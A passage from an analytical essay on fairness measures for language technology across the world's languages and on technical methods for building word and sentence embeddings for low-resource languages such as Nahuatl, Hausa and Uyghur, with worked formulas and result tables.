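The choice of τ strongly affects how much small languages count. With τ = 1, raising Mandarin's utility by 0.01 for its 900 million speakers counts as much as raising Twi's from 0 to 1 for its 9 million. With τ = 0.4, Mandarin has about six times Twi's weight, and with τ = 0 the two languages have equal weight.

Blasi and colleagues calculated a global utility of 0.25 for translation from English and 0.27 for translation into English when counting speakers, but only about 0.005 when counting languages. The last figure is so low mainly because published results covered 101 of some 6,500 languages. The value of τ also affects which languages' improvement would raise global utility most. Counting speakers puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish first. A compromise favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yorùbá, and counting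 languages favours small ones such as Northern Sámi and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia.

The figures depend on some rough assumptions. For translation, the "best possible" score was the highest published score, which was between Serbian and Croatian. These languages are so similar that few other pairs could match that score even with excellent translations, so the translation utilities are probably too low. Blasi and colleagues also assume that everyone who speaks a language understands its standard form, and they warn that a test score may not be proportional to real usefulness.

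*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) turned the measure into a public leaderboard. For finding names, utility was 0.449 per speaker and 0.007 per language. A language with no test data counts as zero, so publishing a test set can raise its utility even if the software its speakers use stays the same. Song and colleagues intended this to reward people who create data. As a result, however, the ranking of "under-served" languages, for which they set τ at 0.4, partly reflects which languages lack test sets. Portuguese was near the top of that ranking, alongside Punjabi and Wu Chinese, although Portuguese speakers have had good language technology for years.

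### The bias score

Global utility measures how much benefit there is, while other measures look at how unevenly it is spread. Bella and colleagues' bias score is the standard deviation of a system's performance *p* across *N* languages, divided by the mean:

$$b = \frac{1}{\bar p}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2}{N-1}}$$

Statisticians call this the coefficient of variation. Bella and colleagues applied it to the average errors in Google's translations of kinship terms into five languages, which were 0.34, 0.38, 0.90, 1.06 and 1.12 steps:

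1. The mean is 3.80 / 5 = 0.76.
2. The differences from the mean are −0.42, −0.38, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.36.
3. Their squares add up to 0.1764 + 0.1444 + 0.0196 + 0.0900 + 0.1296 = 0.56.
4. Dividing by *N* − 1 = 4 gives 0.14, and the square root of that is 0.374.
5. The bias score is 0.374 / 0.76 = 0.49.

By the same formula, the first version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet scores 0.120 and the second 0.023. Among five of Google's language models, the scores ranged from 0.31 for a small version of PaLM to 0.05 for PaLM 2, which was the most accurate of the five.

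The score has a serious weakness as a measure of fairness. A system that scores 0.4 in each of two languages has a bias of 0, while one that scores 0.9 in one language and 0.5 in the other has a mean of 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.283 and a bias of 0.40. The second system looks much less fair, although it serves both groups of speakers better. Adding a language can cause a similar problem. If a system scores 0.9 in English and French and its developers add Twi at 0.5, its bias rises from 0 to 0.30, although nobody has lost anything and Twi speakers have gained a usable tool.

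The score also depends on whether one counts successes or errors. If a system is right 98% of the time in one language and 90% in another, its bias is 0.06 when calculated from the accuracies and 0.94 when calculated from the error rates of 2% and 10%. Google Translate's score of 0.49 comes from errors, so it can't be compared with the wordnet's 0.120, which comes from coverage. If all five kinship errors shrank by 0.3 steps, every translation would be better on average, but the bias would rise to 0.81.

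Bella and colleagues designed the score to find faults in a system's structure, and they recommend balancing the training data across languages before calculating it. It is useful for that purpose, for instance when comparing two database formats on the same test, but it isn't enough on its own to decide which product treats speakers more fairly.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, make the same criticism of the coefficient of variation and of the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between all pairs of scores, divided by twice the mean:

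$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |p_i-p_j|}{2N^2\bar p}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all languages have equal scores and close to 1 when only one language has a score above 0. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) reports an average of 0.77 for Indian languages and compares it with 0.61 to 0.68 for incomes worldwide. The coefficient depends heavily on languages with no test data. GlobalBench's Gini for finding names in text is 0.992 across 6,671 languages. Only 60 of them had any score, so the value would be 0.991 even if those 60 scores were equal.

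Sen welfare, one of the measures that Uppadhyay and colleagues discuss, avoids the worst of these problems. It multiplies the mean score by 1 − *G*, where *G* is the Gini coefficient. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have a Gini of 0.143, so their welfare is 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.6, while scores of 0.4 and 0.4 get 0.4. This is equivalent to a weighted average in which lower scores count more. With two languages, the worse one counts three times as much as the better one. An improvement in any language therefore raises the result, so the measure can't reward levelling down. It still ignores how many people speak each language.

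### Are better models fairer?

Raw averages are also unreliable for comparing languages because different tests cover different languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) examines 11 datasets, and Haitian Creole appears in only one, an easy one. Haitian Creole ranks among the ten best-served languages by average score, but falls to 34th of 53 after adjustment for the test's difficulty.

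To make this correction, they assume that a score *s* is a sum of separate effects for the language ℓ, the task *t* and the model *m*, plus an error ε:

$$s_{\ell,t,m} = \mu + \alpha_\ell + \beta_t + u_m + \varepsilon$$

The "performance potential" of a language on a task is the score an average model would get, μ + α_ℓ + β_t. Averaging this over the tasks gives the language's potential, which shows how well current models generally serve it. Hu and colleagues judge a single model by dividing each of its scores by the corresponding potential, which separates gaps particular to that model from gaps that all models share. The mean of these ratios measures the model's overall quality, and their coefficient of variation measures its unevenness.

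They conclude that better models are not always fairer. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The other two follow from the scores they list for XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model | Overall quality | Unevenness | Lowest and highest XNLI score | Bias score on XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 | 68–85 | 0.06 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.04 | 0.19 | 50–81 | 0.12 |
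| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 | 68–85 | 0.06 |
| XGLM | 0.73 | 0.10 | 43–53 | 0.05 |

XGLM performs the most evenly across languages of the four models, mainly because it is weak in all of them. Its best language on XNLI scores well below GPT-4's worst.

The comparison between GPT-4 and multilingual BERT is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues calculate unevenness over all combinations of language and task, so a model that is good at one task and poor at another looks unfair even if it does each task equally well in every language. On XNLI, where both models were tested on the same task and languages, GPT-4 was more even. Among the OpenAI models in the study, the newer ones were both better and more even. The general conclusion that a better model is not necessarily fairer still stands, but these results aren't evidence that quality and equality usually conflict. The models are also several generations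 old.

Hu and colleagues consider equal results unrealistic while resources are so unequal. They call a model fair if every language reaches the level achievable with current resources, a form of equal opportunity. But they estimate that level, the language's potential, from the performance of existing models. Wolof, a language of Senegal, has a potential of 23 and Dutch one of 80, so a model that scores 23 in Wolof and 80 in Dutch counts as perfectly fair. If every developer neglects Wolof, the standard for Wolof falls. Hu and colleagues publish the potentials separately, and anyone who uses their measure of unevenness should look at those too.

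### Is the gap anybody's fault?

A common defence of unequal tools is that they reflect the available data, not a decision to favour anyone. For word vectors, a lack of data is often the immediate cause of poor quality. When Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of the Quechua one, the Spanish vectors did just as badly as the Quechua ones.

However, the same data can produce larger or smaller gaps depending on the design. Most language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the whole training corpus. If most of the corpus is in English, most merges shorten English text, and words in other languages stay in more pieces, so they take more computation to process. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes a variant that, before each merge,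 finds the language it currently compresses worst and merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. This puts the worst-off language first, as Rawls's rule does, but slightly reduces overall compression.

How much data a language has depends partly on people's decisions. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers did not get more citations for covering more languages, so researchers had little career incentive to add them. Choudhury and Deshpande describe a principle of desert, under which a gap is acceptable if it reflects how much work people have put into a language, but not if it comes from luck, such as having a grammar that resembles English. This seems too lenient, because speakers mostly had no say in how much work researchers and companies did.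 For example, a Yorùbá speaker whose school taught only in English did not choose for the Yorùbá Wikipedia to be short.

Uppadhyay and colleagues examined what explains the gaps between languages in seven recent open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. The average score on knowledge questions rose from 0.43 for the languages with the least data to 0.68 for those with the most, and on reasoning from 0.38 to 0.71. Observable features of the languages accounted for 79% of the variation between them on knowledge and 92% on reasoning. They call most of the gap "structural", but the features include how much data a language has as well as its script, family and distance from English, so the percentages don't separate the effects of data from those of design. The best single predictor was how closely a model's internal vectors for a language resembled those for English. This resemblance may improve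 performance, or it may just be another effect of having more data.

### Do speakers need tools in every language?

Many speakers of small languages also use a larger one, and for some purposes a good tool in the larger language may be enough. Bella and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that trade languages such as Swahili and Hausa let people from different communities understand each other, and citing the linguist Steven Bird's proposal to use these languages as bridges to local ones. A better Swahili search engine would help speakers of many smaller languages in East Africa, probably sooner than a separate search engine for each language would.

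But the argument doesn't justify the present distribution of effort. Blasi and colleagues counted the speakers of each language who don't know English. They found about 233 million such speakers of Bengali and two studies of translation between Bengali and English. German had 30 million such speakers and 58 studies. If knowing English reduces a group's claim to technology, German should have had fewer studies than Bengali. Also, people who can get by in a second language may still lose something when they have to describe a relative or an illness in it.

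Limited resources are a stronger objection. Nobody can build a large language model from scratch for each of 7,000 languages, and money spent on a language with 500 speakers cannot be spent on one with 50 million. But how far this matters depends on the tool. Blasi and colleagues note that programs for inflecting words can be reasonably accurate when trained on small, carefully checked datasets, and shared tasks had tested such programs in more than 140 languages. Lemmatisers need similar knowledge of word forms, so cost is a weaker excuse for a missing lemmatiser than for a missing translation system.

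Finally, all the measures above treat a low score as a shortfall, even if speakers have refused the tool or would rather have something else. Blasi and colleagues say that their figures can't replace a detailed study of what each group needs. Their formula should give zero demand to a language that nobody wants a tool for, but they estimate demand only from the number of speakers. But one community's refusal doesn't justify giving poor tools to another that wants good ones, and the objection has little force for languages like Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

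### Gaps among speakers of one language

A language's average can also hide differences between its speakers. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, measured these with a dataset called MozArt. They took 100 sentences from the European Parliament in English, Spanish, German and French, and removed the same word from all four versions. Then 240 people, 60 for each language, filled in ten gaps each. Half were women, and half were not native speakers of the language. The researchers checked how often a model's first guess matched a person's answer, and calculated the standard deviation across the four groups. These are the percentages for XLM-R, the most accurate of the three models:

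| Group | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native men | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| Native women | 16.0 | 15.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
| Non-native men | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| Non-native women | 20.0 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Average | 17.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

German had the highest average but also the largest differences between groups. German speakers would rank as the best served in a comparison between languages, but the model matched non-native women in German less often than any group in Spanish. German also had the largest differences with the other two models.

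Each group gave only about 150 answers per language, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of two or three points. The differences in English, Spanish and French could easily be due to chance. The gap between native and non-native speakers of German is probably real, but it isn't clearly unfair. Non-native speakers may choose less usual words, and a model that predicts the usual word could still serve them well. The study also covers only four large European languages.

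There is a little evidence for other languages. Blasi and colleagues report that systems for answering spoken questions were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. The differences between regional varieties of Arabic were small, but the systems did worse on all of them than on Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks at home.

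## Which technical remedies work, and how much data do they need?

The choice of remedy depends on which resources a language already has. Some remedies need only a few million words of plain text. Others need a dictionary, a related language with more data, or a multilingual model that already partly covers the language. The methods with the best results mostly need such a model, so they can't be used for many of the languages with the worst tools.

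### A few million words of text

A project with a small corpus can train static vectors from scratch. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues did this with 6.6 million words of Nahuatl. Their test had 30 sentences, each with five others to rank by how close they were in meaning, and they compared the program's rankings with those of native speakers. The measure was Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

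where *C* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Five sentences make ten pairs, so a program that orders eight of them correctly scores 0.6. Random rankings average 0.

fastText scored 0.459, which means that it ordered about 73% of the pairs correctly. Facebook's released fastText vectors for Nahuatl scored 0.24, or 62%. The new corpus is far from ideal, since half of it is religious text and it mixes about 25 varieties of the language. But as with Yorùbá and Twi, better text made more difference than any of the refinements the researchers tried afterwards.

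One refinement was to copy the whole corpus up to 30 times and train on the copies:

| Method | Original corpus | Best result with copies | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.459 | 0.495 | 10 |
| word2vec | 0.357 | 0.483 | 22 |
| GloVe | 0.209 | 0.216 | 6 |

Copying the text adds no information. It probably helps because each copy gives the program another pass through the same text, which an engineer can also get by changing a setting. It may also lift rare words over the frequency cut-off. If the cut-off is five, a word that occurs once in the original text gets a vector when the corpus contains five copies of that text. That would help explain why word2vec gained more than fastText, which can build vectors for rare words from their pieces. The results with copies are slightly inflated because they are the best of 16 corpus sizes on the same test. FastText's gain is about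 five more correct pairs out of 300.

Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Two New Context-Free Nahuatl Grammars for Automatic Corpora Expansion*, added artificial sentences instead. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that replace a symbol with other symbols or with words, whatever surrounds it. One of their rules replaces "sentence" with a verb, a subject and an object, and other rules fill in each part, giving sentences such as *kitta tlakatl kalli* ("a man sees a house"). With 27 verbs, 42 nouns and a few dozen markers of time, place and negation, the better of their two grammars could produce over a trillion sentences. The researchers generated about 1.9 million sentences, containing 6 million words, which is nearly as much text as the real corpus.

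Adding these sentences raised fastText's best score from 0.493 to 0.540. Of the eight language models tested in June 2025, only Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 did better, though newer models would probably score higher. The grammar is also very narrow. Its verbs are all in the third person singular of the present tense, and it includes only 42 nouns, so fastText can't learn anything from it about the meaning of others.

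Both gains are uncertain. The two studies seem to have used the same corpus, yet fastText without any expansion scored 0.459 in one and 0.493 in the other. The grammar study standardised the spelling first and reported maximum scores instead of averages, and those choices made nearly as much difference as copying the corpus ten times. With only 30 sentences to rank against, chance alone could shift a score by about 0.07. For the test in both studies, a bilingual speaker translated the sentences from Spanish and five people agreed on the correct rankings. But the checks on the artificial sentences were automatic, and the researchers found their filter against nonsense, such as a fruit that walks, impractical for the larger grammar.

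Small corpora often contain names and loanwords from other languages, and developers have to decide whether to remove them. Huang and Wu (2026), in *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona*, suggest keeping them. They trained word2vec on chat messages in Toki Pona, a constructed language with about 130 words, and words of the same category lay closer together when they kept the sentences containing outside words. They acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis for natural languages. A Toki Pona word occurs tens of thousands of times on average in their corpus, while most words in a small natural corpus are rare.

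### Vectors from spelling

fastText still stores a vector for each word and each character sequence. Rich Character Embedding, the method that Schneider and colleagues propose, calculates a word's vector from its letters every time:

1. It splits the word into characters and treats capitals and accents as separate symbols. *Liberté* becomes a capital sign, *l*, *i*, *b*, *e*, *r*, *t*, an acute accent and *e*.
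2. A transformer, the type of neural network that BERT uses, reads this sequence and produces one vector for the word.
3. During training, the program uses the vector to predict the letters of the neighbouring words, to identify those neighbours that are common words, and to reproduce the letters of the word itself.

The last goal makes the vector keep information about spelling, including word endings. A second version adds a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of letters.

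Schneider and colleagues compared the vectors with fastText in Faroese, Latin and Uzbek. In their odd-one-out test, the program sees ten words from one category, such as vehicles, and one from another. It picks the word whose vector is furthest from the average of all 11, so guessing would be right 9% of the time:

| Language | fastText | Transformer | Convolutional | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
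| Faroese | 8% | 13% | 12% | 29% |
| Latin | 10% | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| Uzbek | 10% | 17% | 36% | 39% |

The new vectors are clearly better on this test, but the fastText scores are suspicious. In a second test, the researchers checked how many of a word's three nearest neighbours came from the same category. Chance would give 11% or 12%. fastText scored 20% to 25%, only slightly behind the combined version's 25% to 27%. The fastText vectors therefore contain some meaning, and their odd-one-out scores may be low for another reason. For instance, a word with an unusually long vector can be furthest from the average whatever it means.

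The method also did little for Faroese inside a contextual model. In a task that involved choosing the right continuation of a text, replacing the usual word pieces with character-based vectors raised the German score from 54% to 63%, but all Faroese scores were between 24% and 29% with either method. Guessing would give about the same result if the test had four options, like the English test it imitates.

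Faroese is a small language, so its data really was scarce, but the team compiled the word lists itself and does not mention having Faroese or Uzbek speakers check them. The software also handles only the Latin alphabet for now, which excludes Erzya, Komi and Amharic.

### A dictionary and some text

Alnajjar gave each word in an endangered language the average vector of its translations and then had at most 1,690 sentences for adjusting it. Eder, Hangya and Fraser (2020), in *Anchor-based Bilingual Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages*, used a similar starting point and measured how much text the adjustment needs. Words in the dictionary start with the vectors of their English translations, and all other words start with random vectors. Ordinary word2vec training then adjusts the vectors, moving words without a translation towards neighbours that are already in roughly the right place.

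They simulated scarcity by cutting a German news corpus down to various sizes. The scores show how often a correct English translation was among the five nearest words. For comparison, they also trained German fastText vectors separately and mapped them onto English:

| German text, in tokens | Separate training, then mapping | Starting from translations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 0.6% | 4.5% |
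| 5 million | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 10 million | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| 20 million | 32.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 million | 45.1% | 48.5% |

With 5 to 20 million tokens, starting from translations helped about as much as doubling the text. Below a million tokens, neither method was useful. The new vectors also matched human ratings of similarity between German words better than ordinary word2vec vectors did, so the benefit isn't limited to translation.

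German news is clean and has standard spelling, so the simulated results are probably better than a real low-resource language would give. Eder and colleagues also tried Hiligaynon, a language of the Philippines, with 350,000 tokens of text and a dictionary of 1,100 words that a native speaker had translated. They found the right translation for 4.3% of the test words, compared with 0.5% in earlier work. Judging by these percentages, the test probably covered about 117 words, so 4.3% would be five words.

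### Adding a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can record synonyms, opposites and related words as well as the translations a dictionary lists. To build *GrEmLIn*, a collection of static vectors, Gurgurov and colleagues trained GloVe vectors for 87 languages on web text. They then used ConceptNet, a graph that links everyday words and phrases in 304 languages, to improve the vectors for the 72 of the 87 languages that it covers.

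They first turned the graph into vectors. For each pair of words *a* and *b*, they calculated

$$\text{PPMI}(a,b) = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right)$$

where *p(a,b)* is the pair's share of all links, and *p(a)* and *p(b)* are the shares that involve each word. The value is high when two words are linked more often than chance would predict. (In practice they also smoothed the probabilities.) Singular value decomposition then compressed each word's long list of values to 300 numbers.

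For words that appear in both the text and the graph, they joined the two vectors and compressed the result again. Most words in the text aren't in the graph. For these, the researchers found the matrix *W* that best converts the plain GloVe vectors *x* into the improved vectors *z* of the shared words:

$$\min_W \sum_i \|Wx_i - z_i\|^2$$

*W* was then applied to the whole vocabulary. A word outside the graph benefits only from general patterns, because the graph contains no facts about that word.

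The next table gives average scores for the version that uses the whole multilingual graph. XLM-R is a contextual model, and E5 is a multilingual text-embedding model:

| Test | Languages | fastText | GloVe | GloVe with graph | XLM-R | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 4 | 40.7 | 29.8 | 38.3 | 3.4 | 18.3 |
| Sentiment | 23 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 42.1 | 41.2 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 54.5 |
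| Topic | 57 | 52.9 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 77.9 |

The graph improved GloVe on every test. The first row makes E5 and XLM-R look worse than they are, since both models are designed for whole sentences and that test uses single words. On the other tests E5 was well ahead, though it needs far more computing power than a table of vectors.

Scores on the topic test differed greatly between languages. For languages in which GloVe had vectors for over 95% of the test's words, the graph-enhanced vectors averaged 73.5 and E5 averaged 86.3. For languages with less than 80% coverage, the graph-enhanced vectors averaged 30.3 and E5 67.2. Yorùbá scored 26.4 with the graph-enhanced vectors, 34.1 with fastText and 66.3 with E5. Wolof, Kurdish and Khmer scored between 9 and 13, no better than guessing among seven topics. Khmer is usually written without spaces between words, which may be why a program that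 looks words up in a table finds so few of them.

Text is scarce for many of the 87 languages, but they also include Danish, Romanian and Ukrainian, which have plenty. *GrEmLIn* is a good choice when a developer needs something small and fast for a language with a fair amount of web text, but it is close to useless for Wolof.

### A related larger language

Turkish and Uyghur are related and share many words, but Turkish uses the Latin alphabet and Uyghur a form of the Arabic one, so a method that compares letters misses the resemblance. In *Adapting Word Embeddings to New Languages with Morphological and Phonological Subword Representations*, Chaudhary, Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore converted both languages into the International Phonetic Alphabet. They then represented each word as the average of the vectors of its sound sequences, its lemma and its grammatical properties. For example,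 the Uyghur word for "he or she can't care for" is transcribed as *qarijalmajdu*, and it has the lemma *qari* and properties including "negative" and "present". Many of these parts also occur in Turkish, so training on both languages together provides more examples of them.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on finding names in Uyghur, with help from Turkish, and in Bengali, with help from Hindi. These are some of the F-scores:

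| Word vectors | Uyghur | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| None (random numbers) | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| word2vec, own text only | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| fastText, own text only | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| Letters, lemma and properties, own text only | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| Letters, lemma and properties, with the larger language | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Sounds, lemma and properties, with the larger language | 55.0 | 60.3 |

Adding Turkish through letters made the Uyghur score worse, while adding it through sounds made it better. The best Uyghur score, 56.2, came from using sounds and lemmas without the grammatical properties.

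The paper's method beat the best vectors trained on the language's own text by 3.7 points for Uyghur and 7.5 for Bengali. Some of those gains may come from labelled names in the larger language, which the name-finding program seems to have also used. The abstract gives larger gains of 15.2 and 9.7, but these are over a weak alternative that mapped vectors through poor dictionaries. The larger language didn't improve translation into English, where Uyghur scored at most 23.7 with Turkish and 23.9 without it.

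The Uyghur data came from a real exercise in building tools quickly for a new language, and native speakers marked the names in the training text. But the corpus had 27 million tokens, four times as many as the Nahuatl corpus. The Bengali corpus had over 140 million, which the researchers cut to a comparable size. The method also needs a program that finds lemmas and endings. The researchers built simple ones for Hindi and Bengali in only two to three weeks, although they suspect the Hindi one lemmatised poorly.

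Where no large language is closely related, one can try to get there in steps. Hangya, Severini and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages using Anchors*, extended the method of starting from translations to chains of languages. For Hiligaynon, they began with English vectors and added Spanish, then Indonesian and finally Hiligaynon. Each new language started from its translations in all the previous ones. They tested eight real languages, and the scores show how often the right translation was among the ten nearest words:

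| Language | Text, in tokens | Mapping | Starting from English | Chain of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 32 million | 29.4% | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| Tagalog | 11 million | 17.8% | 32.0% | 33.8% |
| Icelandic | 10 million | 12.7% | 21.7% | 23.2% |
| Swahili | 9 million | 10.7% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Chuvash | 4 million | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Yakut | 3 million | 0.4% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Faroese | 2 million | 0.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
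| Hiligaynon | 0.35 million | 0.0% | 8.5% | 10.2% |

Starting from translations helped much more than the chain, which slightly lowered the scores for Swahili and Yakut. Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, did worse than Faroese despite having twice as much text. It started with translations for only 170 English words, while Faroese had 4,505. A better dictionary may therefore help such a language more than another million words of text.

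Adding a more closely related intermediate language can lower accuracy. When Hangya and colleagues inserted Icelandic between Norwegian and Faroese, the Faroese score fell from 13.7% to 8.8%. Icelandic had less than a tenth as much text as Norwegian. They conclude that the quality of the intermediate vectors matters more than how closely the languages are related.

These results probably overstate what an average small language can expect. Hangya and colleagues also tried Zulu and Xhosa, but left them out because they couldn't get good dictionaries and the scores were close to zero. They checked translations against a dictionary compiled from Wiktionary rather than asking speakers to judge them, so a valid translation missing from the dictionary counted as an error.

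### A multilingual model

E5's lead on the topic test suggests that a multilingual model is the best starting point for any language it covers. Coverage has grown quickly. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) describe mmBERT, a contextual model trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, roughly a quarter of the world's total. They added over 1,700 of these only in the short final phase of training, and report that this greatly improved performance and made the most of the little text available.

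To turn a contextual model into a good text-embedding model, developers train it further on sentence triplets. The example with a similar meaning is called the positive, and the one with a different meaning the negative. The usual method minimises a contrastive loss. For sentence *i* in a batch of *M* triplets, it is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s(h_i,\,h_i^+)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(e^{s(h_i,\,h_j^+)/T}+e^{s(h_i,\,h_j^-)/T}\right)}$$

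Here *h_i* is the vector of the sentence, *h_i*⁺ and *h_i*⁻ are the vectors of its positive and negative examples, *s* is cosine similarity, and *T* is a small constant that magnifies differences. In a batch with only one triplet and *T* = 0.1, if the positive has a cosine of 0.8 and the negative 0.6, the loss is −log(e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶)) = 0.127. If training lowers the negative's cosine to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007. In a larger batch, the examples of all the other sentences also serve as negatives.

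Basoz and colleagues used Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, to write triplets for languages that had no human-written ones. When they simply asked for examples in the target language, the Turkish output contained stray German, Russian, Chinese and Vietnamese words. Many of the negative examples only inserted a "not", which teaches the embedding model little.

Their best method, XL-LoRA, avoids this by having the generator write in English:

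1. They collected about 10,000 sentences in 14 languages, with English positives and negatives. The languages included Swahili and Turkish, but of the seven languages in the later tests, only Hindi.
2. They used these to train the generator with LoRA, a technique that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.
3. For each target language, they gave the generator about 275,000 ordinary sentences, and it wrote an English positive and negative for each.
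4. They trained XLM-R or mmBERT on these mixed-language triplets with the contrastive loss.

The embedding model is trained to place a Turkish sentence near English sentences with the same meaning, using positive and negative English examples. For a Turkish sentence about cars that did not go to a station selling cheap petrol, the positive example is a paraphrase, while the negative example says that all the cars drive to the most expensive station. The method needs only plain text in the target language.

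The scores below are correlations with human ratings of how similar or related two sentences are, multiplied by 100. "Combined adapters" is another of the team's methods, which merges one set of LoRA weights for the task with others for the language and generates examples in the target language:

| Training | Hausa, XLM-R | Hausa, mmBERT | Korean, XLM-R | Korean, mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 21.7 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
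| Plain sentences in the language | 45.4 | 25.5 | 70.9 | 58.0 |
| English triplets written by people | 48.2 | 29.4 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Generated examples, simple request | 47.4 | 45.2 | 69.9 | 68.0 |
| Generated examples, combined adapters | 49.5 | 42.1 | 74.7 | 72.6 |
| Generated examples, XL-LoRA | 58.4 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 72.6 |

Much of the rise from 4.1 to 58.4 in Hausa reflects how poorly XLM-R embeds text before training. Training it on English triplets alone, with no Hausa, already raised the score to 48.2. In Hausa, XL-LoRA improved on the English triplets by 10 points with XLM-R and 27 with mmBERT. Across all seven languages, the average improvement was 1.9 points with XLM-R and 5.5 with mmBERT.

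In Korean, XL-LoRA did 7 points worse than the English triplets with both models. A language that multilingual models already handle well may gain more from carefully written English examples than from generated ones. But this depends on the task, because XL-LoRA beat the English triplets even in Korean when Basoz and colleagues tested passage search. With XLM-R, the right passage was among the first ten results 92% of the time, up from 87%. In Hausa, the figure rose from 54% to 80%.

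The test languages are Hausa, Korean, Afrikaans, Hindi, Marathi, Telugu and Indonesian. Triplets were scarce in most of them, but none is as short of plain text as Nahuatl is. Human raters supplied the correct answers for the similarity tests. The researchers examined examples of generated sentences in English and Turkish, so it isn't clear whether a Hausa speaker ever checked that the English positives matched the Hausa sentences.

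### Does the quality of the training examples matter?

When Basoz and colleagues replaced machine translations with human ones, supplemented by generated examples, average scores on three search tests rose by between 1 and 4 points. This suggests a smaller effect than they imply when they call good human translations "absolutely crucial" for training the generator.

*Less is More* (2026), the study of Armenian search, found that data quality had even less effect. The team used a language model to translate the titles and texts of Reddit posts into Armenian, then trained a version of the E5 embedding model to match each title with its text. The translations were so bad that a corrector had to make about 70 edits per 100 words in a sample of 100 pairs. Even so, training on 10,000 of these pairs raised the share of questions with the right document in the first 20 results from 58% to 79%, compared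 with 81% for 10,000 carefully prepared pairs.

That test had only 185 questions, so the difference between 79% and 81% is three questions, but the rise from 58% is far too large to be chance. A strength of the study is that the team wrote the questions in Armenian instead of translating them, and two independent reviewers checked them. The same 10,000 posts in Georgian raised the average score on a general benchmark from 71 to 76.

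The study's title is only partly justified. Training on a million pairs instead of 10,000 lowered the search score to 74%. But when the team averaged the weights of the trained and original models, the score was 84% with a million pairs and 79% with 10,000. A different model, EmbeddingGemma, kept improving with more data, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 63 with 10,000 pairs to 70 with a million. Fewer than 10,000 pairs gave clearly worse results. So 10,000 is a reasonable first target for a model that already knows the language fairly well, but it may not be enough for other models.

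The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they used translations for different purposes. The embedding model only has to learn to match a Reddit title to its own text among thousands of others, and even a badly translated title is usually close enough for that. In XL-LoRA, the generator learns from the translations what counts as the same meaning, so it can repeat a translation mistake in any of the 275,000 triplets it writes.

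Both methods also rely on models that already work in the language. The Armenian team discarded about half of its translated pairs with an automatic filter, which used E5's vectors to check whether the meaning had been preserved. The filter would be unreliable for a language that E5 handles poorly. XL-LoRA would have a similar problem in Erzya if the generator misinterpreted the sentences, since its English positives would be fluent but mean something else.

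## Who should build and control resources for small languages?

Most of these methods need very little help from speakers. An engineer can train vectors or generate sentence triplets for a language that nobody on the team can read. Some researchers think this is the only realistic way to reach thousands of languages. Others want speakers to decide what gets built, check the data and own the results.

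### The case for covering many languages at once

The main argument for automated methods is the number of languages. The world has over 7,000, and building a transducer for just one can take years. Once a program for training word vectors exists, adding another language takes little more than computer time. Bella and colleagues mostly criticise this approach, but they call the recent progress undeniable. By early 2024, Google Translate supported 133 languages, and Meta said its translation project had passed 200.

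Large multilingual models have also helped people who work on particular languages. Adelani adapted one to 17 African languages, nine of which were absent from its original training. He also compared ways of translating news for 21 African languages, and found that the most effective was training a large existing translation model further on a small number of good sentence pairs. So few pairs would probably have been of little use without the large model.

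Some supporters also argue that technology keeps languages alive. According to the invitation to a 2019 conference at UNESCO in Paris, languages without language technology "will be less and less used". There is much less evidence that technology keeps languages alive than there is for the gains in coverage.

### The case for putting speakers in charge

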